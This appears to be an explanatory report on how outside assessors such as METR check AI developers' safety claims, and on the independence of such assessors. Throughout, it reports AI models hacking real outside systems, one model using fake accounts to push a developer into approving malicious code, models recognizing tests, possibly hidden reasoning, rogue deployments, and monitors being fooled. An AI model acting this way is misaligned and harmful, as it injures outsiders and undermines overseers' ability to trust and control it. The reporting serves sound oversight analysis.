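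SB 53's exemptions partly answer Sacks's objection, since exempt startups have no compliance costs under the law. But he was objecting to state regulation in general, and several differing state laws could burden a startup even if SB 53 exempts it.

The charge that developers' warnings are marketing is most plausible for warnings that make a product sound powerful. A company that says its model could break into any browser is also advertising the model's programming skill. Warnings that a model hides its objectives or ignores its instructions are much less useful for sales. If marketing were the main motive, companies would emphasize what criminals could do with their models and play down the models' own misbehavior.

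There is some evidence that commercial incentives shape what Anthropic says. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and did not show misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. But Anthropic also publishes unflattering results in its system cards and risk reports. Its prospectus includes some too, although the law gave the company a strong reason to be frank there.

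Some warnings come from people who gain no sales from them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in 2026 and said that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives." A colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, and Amodei's estimate is between 10% and 25%. These numbers are personal judgments and could be far too high, but the resignation makes it harder to believe that the fear is only a sales technique.

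Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of AI have also brought it political trouble. It kept making them after the president began attacking it, when a company that wanted only to sell software could have stopped. This suggests that Anthropic believes its warnings but does not prove it, because the company may still expect its reputation to be worth more than the contracts it loses.

### An interested party can be right

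A developer's commercial interest in a claim makes the claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't change what the model can do. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer then announces that it is. If the developer would have said the same about a safe model, the reader has learned nothing and should stay at 30%, not conclude that the model is safe. If the developer is twice as likely to make the announcement about a dangerous model as about a safe one, the chance rises to 46%.

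The same applies to critics. Sacks was a venture capitalist before joining the White House, and investors in startups often benefit from lighter rules. His complaint about state laws could still be correct. The Brookings Institution, which published Vipra and Korinek's paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. The paper still recommends that governments consider regulating the leading AI developers like public utilities, which those donors are unlikely to welcome. Its argument that the market tends toward monopoly depends on the costs of training and running models, so anyone with the figures can check it.

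Sincere people can also be wrong in ways that suit them. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argued that Anthropic can influence the industry's safety practices far more effectively if it is at the frontier. This may well be true, since competitors have little reason to copy a company that is falling behind. But it also means Anthropic's leaders can see almost anything that keeps the company competitive as good for safety, including the computing commitments that now put them under so much pressure to sell.

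## How do outside assessors check safety claims, and what have they found?

A developer's commercial motive is a reason to check its safety claims, and outside assessors can do so in two main ways. They can test a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. They can also check whether the evidence supports the developer's case that the model is safe.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. Based on the evidence it had, METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

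A test like this doesn't measure the company's monitoring or security, which might stop a dangerous model from doing harm. Developers usually support their case for safety with test results and claims about these protections and how they trained the model. A reviewer has to judge whether each claim is true and whether the claims together justify the conclusion.

### The steps of a review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how METR checked a safety claim made by Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning the training data of its successors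 or copying itself out of the company's control.

They gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was low. Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

Anthropic then gave METR an unredacted draft, an internal critique of that draft and sample data from earlier tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published.

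One item on the list led to a correction. Monitoring a model depends partly on reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If training rewards reassuring text, the model may learn to leave out its real reasons. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this text. When METR asked for details, the company checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders who had only the public report could hardly have noticed the mistake.

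METR also used its own earlier measurements of how long a task each model could complete. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on examples of misbehavior it had collected, but decided that the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into its newer models, so part of the case still relied on the company's own estimates.

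For each major claim, METR then judged whether the company had provided adequate information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. METR had no critical objections, which would have led it to reject the main conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two versions, so the public saw a better report than METR first received, and a milder review.

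Before METR published the review, Anthropic checked it for confidential information and changed nothing. METR acknowledged that its practices would not yet withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and accepting the evidence

By November 2026, METR had reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments about risk. It agreed with the company's conclusion every time, but its opinion of the evidence varied.

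| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Strong enough overall |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed | Inadequate |
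| October 20, 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models, as of July | Agreed, as a best guess | Far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence |
| November 5, 2026 | Low risk from automated research, as of July | Agreed, but the models may already have crossed a warning threshold | The public wording was less informative than the private report |

METR can agree with a developer's conclusion because of things it knows from elsewhere, including its own tests. The published evidence is sufficient only if a reader who had just the developer's report should believe the conclusion. The difference matters most for the next model, because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method will probably use that method again, and the answer may then be wrong.

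In October 2025, METR's main worry was that training could teach a model to pursue a bad goal, or to recognize a test, without the model ever writing about it, which Anthropic's tests might miss. METR thought this was unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

METR had more doubts about Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed fully with Anthropic about five of eight routes to catastrophe and mostly about the other three. METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analyzed in depth how often the model recognized them and how that changed its behavior. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the company's alignment assessment had not caught. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomy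 was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably.

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 seemed worryingly good at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

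METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer who must decide before a model's release does not have that evidence.

A later discovery illustrates another weakness in it. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some that its earlier search for incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they contained a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real outside system. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken in that January, before METR's review.

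METR was referring to public use, so this does not contradict its finding. The break-in happened during a cybersecurity test, and the model had been told that it was in a simulation. But an incident involving this model had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so how reassuring an absence of known incidents is depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

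### The missing survey answer

METR came closest to rejecting a conclusion in its May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, because it could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show whether this was true. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

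The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely," which meant a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while putting the chance at 40%, which is far from a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write in a number.

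The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and one table covered abilities "we don't expect to see." Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely." Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to these five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

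One of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR privately that this person had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In fact, 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

One answer in 16 doesn't change the overall result much, and METR did not treat the error as critical. But the error allowed Anthropic to report unanimity on the most important question, and METR learned of the error only through private correspondence. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, so it also wrote an updated review without this objection. It published both reviews and told readers to rely on the original.

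METR objected to the argument as well as the survey. It argued that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI that can't replace researchers could still greatly speed up progress by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report.

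### The two reviews of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made a much more elaborate case. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, including that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

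In the review of October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

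A safety assurance that depends on a model's limited abilities stops holding as those abilities grow. If a model has a harmful goal but lacks the skill to achieve it, a more skilled successor with the same goal and safeguards could be dangerous. An assurance based on strong safeguards might last longer.

The November 5 review dealt with automated research. METR thought the July models might have crossed a threshold meant as an early warning, so the risk of catastrophe could still have been low at the time even if they had crossed it. How close the models were depended on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and the public and private versions of the company's report gave different impressions.

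In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. That is below two, so Anthropic's public statement could be literally true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

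Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, saying that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### How much does AI speed up Anthropic's research?

METR published a separate study of this question on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks. The researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times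 as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

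When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own record may be the better guide.

It is harder to establish how much of the speedup comes from AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic now works at twice its old pace, it would work at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. But METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

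Some employees gave much higher estimates, up to 12 times in informal polls on the company's internal chat in October, but METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Models do not improve as fast as code output grows, since someone still has to choose the right experiments and wait for the results.

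METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on its own. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

News reports simplified the result. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, most of which have clear right answers. Progress on messier work, such as managing a project whose goals keep changing, could be slower.

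### What the speedup means for Anthropic's call to slow down

When Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, one of his main reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI development. METR's study supports that warning with internal data that other outsiders do not have. It is also evidence that Anthropic was contributing to the problem, since the company was speeding up while asking everyone to slow down.

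Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But the study makes it harder for Anthropic to treat acceleration as a future danger or as something its competitors are doing. The company's formal report in August also used milder language than Amodei's essay a month later, even though Anthropic already considered a doubling plausible in the private version.

The study also shows how hard it would be to enforce a common speed limit. If companies agreed not to exceed 1.5 times their earlier pace, METR's central estimate of 1.9 would put Anthropic over the limit, but the lowest estimate from the alternative analyses, 1.1, would put it under. Anthropic could choose the analysis that suited it, and its rivals could not check the redacted evidence. An agreement would therefore need to specify in advance which measure to use and who may see the data.

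### Other companies and government tests

A review of one company can't show how dangerous the industry is as a whole. METR, a nonprofit, announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would periodically assess whole companies instead of focusing on single models, and combine the results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first such assessment, which METR published in May 2026.

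METR's assessment concerned rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. This fairly reassuring result doesn't cover subtler ways in which AI might undermine human control, which the assessment left out.

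METR also tested the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. That conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in text that a monitor can read, which is why METR asked in 2025 whether training put pressure on the chain of thought.

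Governments have tested models too. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute said its results supported that rating. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the result is strong evidence of what the models can do but weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could make them do.

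The institute has also found problems that a developer had not reported. In August 2026 it disclosed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By design, the test gave the model internet access and omitted the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. A list of the model's abilities or a benchmark score would not have revealed that it would act this way.

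### Where the tests run out

Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often realize they are being tested.

A good test score can't show whether a model has better values or has only learned to spot tests, because either could produce that score. A model with better values would still behave well when it thinks the situation is real, while one that had only learned to spot tests might not. Cotra describes a similar problem with the alignment benchmarks that companies publish, where it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to game the benchmarks. Evidence from real use is less vulnerable to this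 problem, but it can be collected only after the model is in a position to do harm.

Tests also become outdated quickly. To find the limit of a model's abilities, an assessor needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to tell how much better the model was than earlier ones. METR had the same trouble with Mythos 5 a few months later. Assessors can write harder tasks, but this takes time, and the next model may solve those too.

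Reviews also become outdated. METR began reviewing the February risk report in March 2026 and published the review in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's November 5 verdict concerned models as they stood on July 15, almost four months earlier.

These limits are most serious when a finding of low risk depends on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. In June, METR could not establish from its tests how capable Mythos 5 was. In October, METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Both findings can be correct, since a model can solve every task an assessor has ready and still be unable to escape its developer's control. But when an assessor can no longer find a model's limits with tests, it has to rely more on experience with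 the model in use and on information from the developer whose claim it is checking.

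## Can an assessor be independent of the company it assesses?

An assessor that relies on a developer for evidence is not fully independent of it, but there are other ways to depend on a company. An unpaid assessor may still need permission to publish, while a paid one may have a contract that protects its right to publish bad news. It helps to ask about each kind of dependence separately:

- Who chose the assessor?
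- Who pays it?
- What may it see?
- Who may edit, redact or veto its report?
- What personal ties does its staff have to the company?
- Who may end the arrangement?

Anthropic chose to work with METR in 2026 and could stop. METR took no cash from Anthropic but used its models for free. What METR could see and publish varied from project to project.

### METR's terms in 2026

The table compares five arrangements. The first, which produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), also involved Google, Meta and OpenAI.

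| Project | What METR could see | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models, their chains of thought and other non-public evidence | Each company decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview; ten business days of access to the model | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
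| Misalignment review, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| Study of research acceleration, November 5 | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded team, announced October 15 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |

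Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after receiving Anthropic's feedback on the October review. But a company's veto over publication can distort the record even if every published review is honest. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, three of them unfavorable, and a company vetoed two of those three. Readers would see eight reviews, only one unfavorable. They could account for the missing reviews if METR were free to announce each veto.

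Developers can protect their secrets without a veto. When METR published the Frontier Risk Report in May, it explained that four developers had settled for approving what non-public evidence it disclosed. Anthropic was one of the four, so the October review gave it more control than it had accepted five months earlier.

The November study's weakness was that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Under METR's published approach to risk assessment, dated October 14, METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on them. It did both, and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, which is a lot. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the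 same data.

Anthropic could reasonably worry that details from a study of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors, and publishing them could make the AI race more dangerous. But Anthropic also had an interest in how fast it appeared to be moving, and it decided what to redact. A second outside reviewer, bound by confidentiality, could check whether each redaction fits the stated reason.

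In the Mythos 5.1 test, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few tests itself. It disclosed this, along with Anthropic's right to edit, in a note on independence at the top of its summary.

OpenAI has given METR similar access for at least one narrow purpose. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had tested Anthropic's monitors in the same way in March.

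### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer over a long period instead of examining a finished model or document. Dario Amodei proposed them in September and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic has since brought in six METR employees and given them company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

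Anthropic has no veto over this team's findings, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. It can require redactions only in categories of sensitive information defined in advance, but it decides which evidence belongs in them. If "commercially sensitive" is one of the categories, Anthropic could apply it to almost any figure about its research.

Evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a report. In METR's earlier reviews, Anthropic usually decided which documents METR received, so METR could miss an issue because it didn't know what to ask for. But people who share an office with a company's staff for months may start to see its problems the way the staff do.

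Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is unlikely to share METR's social ties to AI researchers, but in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would learn to use Claude, partly to help clients adopt it. An assessor that earns money when its clients buy Claude has a reason to assess Claude leniently, even if it owns no shares in Anthropic.

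### The case against METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." The most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards for financial auditors, who would normally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

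METR is also not entirely separate from Anthropic financially. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. METR says it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An assessor needs access to the model it is testing, but free tokens for its other work are a benefit it could lose by offending a developer.

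Gyges also describes a less direct link between Anthropic and METR. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, used to support the organization that METR split off from. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a program at the research organization RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always intended the money for METR, but admits having no proof. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If the $10 million was part of that, METR could have refused it and lost only about a seventh of the total.

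METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges concludes that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing. This is true of general supervision, but a single study can be done by a few people. METR's November study took the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks. At that rate, six people could finish about ten such studies a year, which is enough to investigate a few important questions in depth but not to notice everything that goes wrong.

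The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. Expelling METR after inviting it so publicly would hurt Anthropic's reputation, but the threat may influence METR even if nobody mentions it. METR's leaders know that a harsh report could end the access they need to write the next one.

Other critics raise similar objections about the whole field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. The group had published an open letter on the conditions embedded evaluators need, which said developers should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found that people often move between the member organizations, AI companies and charities, and that some of the charities' donors have invested in AI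 companies.

Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, staff are to test potential conflicts such as these by writing down the full details and asking whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity funded by their investors paid the people who inspected them. Most readers would probably trust those inspectors less. This doesn't show that any particular METR report is wrong, but it does make METR's test hard to pass unless METR publishes the details.

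### Effective altruism and the politics of evaluation

Many of these organizations have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom." Critics of the administration call these attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

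Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls METR Anthropic's favored evaluator and objects that its chief executive has advocated open borders. Those views have no bearing on whether METR measured a model correctly. The article also criticizes METR for working with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Gyges objects to METR's link with RAND too, but because some of RAND's money came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

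Critics often treat two possible biases as one. People who are convinced that AI could destroy humanity may exaggerate a model's danger, while people with friends at Anthropic may be too easy on the company. METR's staff could have both biases, but these would distort their reports in opposite directions, so a critic should say which one explains a particular finding.

### How METR and others reply

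METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but in September it faced questions about its investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to a METR spokesperson cited in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing would rule out a conflict from a seat he already held, but not one from talks about a future seat, and it is unclear when those talks began.

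AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to judge what models can do. For example, the METR reviewers who asked how Anthropic had trained a model's reasoning needed to know a great deal about training. That expertise justifies hiring people from the labs, but it doesn't justify letting them assess close friends or recent employers. METR could exclude them from those reviews and still benefit from their knowledge.

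METR's published work is better evidence in its favor. METR called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and revealed that the company had miscounted a survey. A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would have had no reason to publish either finding. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in every review, as both an honest reviewer of low-risk models and a captive one would. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would distinguish the two, but METR has not yet made one.

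In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, and it called its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. Gyges blames METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. The earlier statement provides part of that correction, but it came before the embedded team, so it can't establish how much authority the team has now.

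### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether better terms make auditors more truthful comes from Indian factories. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) described a two-year field experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have regular pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants, and randomly placed 233 of the plants under a new system with these features:

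- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of sites and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported a figure just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the terms of the job rather than from hiring more honest people.

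The plants also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

### What would work for AI

AI assessors have no agreed way to measure the risk that a model escapes human control and no legal limit to compare it with, so even a fully independent assessor could get the answer wrong. A pollution auditor, by contrast, measures a known substance and compares the result with a legal limit. Cotra worries that talk of auditing AI companies before such standards exist puts "the cart before the horse", and wants companies to make more of their evidence public so that researchers can develop them.

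Central payment is the easiest feature to copy. Governments could charge every large developer a fee, and a public body could use the money to pay assessors. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI have combined revenue of about $108 billion a year, so a 0.1% fee on revenue would raise $108 million from those two alone. The fund could also buy tokens at the normal price, which would end the dependence on gifts. The public body would have power over assessors, so it would need public rules for awarding grants. An industry-funded body like the one Google proposes would solve the problem only if the companies had no say over which assessors it paid.

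Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of assessors who can do the same job. If only three organizations were qualified to review a frontier developer, a random draw each year would pick the previous year's assessor a third of the time. Each new assessor would also have to learn how the company works and then keep its secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but developers have good reason to limit how many outsiders hold their secrets. Random assignment would be more practical for narrower tasks that many firms can do, such as testing whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice.

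A second team could repeat some parts of an AI review, such as running the same benchmark, searching the same transcripts or trying to defeat the same monitor. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that assessors' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers guard these closely. A second team also can't repeat a judgment that catastrophic risk is low the way an engineer can repeat a dust measurement, but it can check the facts behind the judgment and publish its own.

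Paying assessors for accuracy has the same limits. It may take years to learn whether a low-risk verdict was right, and until something goes wrong, a correct verdict looks the same as a lucky one. A fund could instead reward assessors for accurate predictions that can be checked within months, such as which tasks the next model will solve.

### Evaluator shopping and licenses

Evaluator shopping can mislead the public even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If the developer hires one of them and publishes the result, the chance of a false clearance is 20%. If it hires all three and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance rises to 49%. To prevent this, a law could make developers register each assessment before it begins and disclose if they cancel it or withhold the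 results. This would be much cheaper than random assignment and wouldn't need a larger pool of assessors.

Under Anthropic's June framework, an agency could seek to delay a company's next release if the evaluator the company hired was not qualified or disinterested enough, so hiring a lenient evaluator would be a risk. But the framework still lets the developer choose its evaluator, and an agency would need clear rules on conflicts of interest. METR might not qualify if those rules count sharing a research center with the company's employees as a conflict.

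Licensing could supply such rules. The agency would set minimum standards for skill, funding and personal ties, and could take away the license of an assessor that broke them. Anthropic suggested exploring this in June, though its leaked draft bill let evaluators certify themselves. Demanding requirements could favor large consulting firms over small nonprofits and critics. The agency could reduce that risk by licensing assessors for particular tasks, since a group that is good at testing biological risks doesn't need to understand a company's whole research program.

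Good assessors can achieve little if the law has them assess the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* points to New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The organization, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company that passed a narrow audit might present it in court as proof that it had been careful.

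Public ratings of assessors could help buyers and lawmakers distinguish careful assessment from automatic approval. A rating body could record how often later incidents contradicted an assessor's findings and how many of its important objections turned out to be right. But ratings would do little to stop a developer from shopping for a lenient assessor if it could still choose the lowest-rated firm. They would work better if an agency accepted reports only from assessors above a certain rating.

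### Government testing

A law can guarantee government testers access to a model, so a company could not turn them away as Anthropic can turn away METR. But government officials may depend on politicians instead. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at CAISSI, apparently the renamed CAISI, to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. An administration could want harsh findings about a company it is attacking, or mild ones if it wants American AI to advance quickly.

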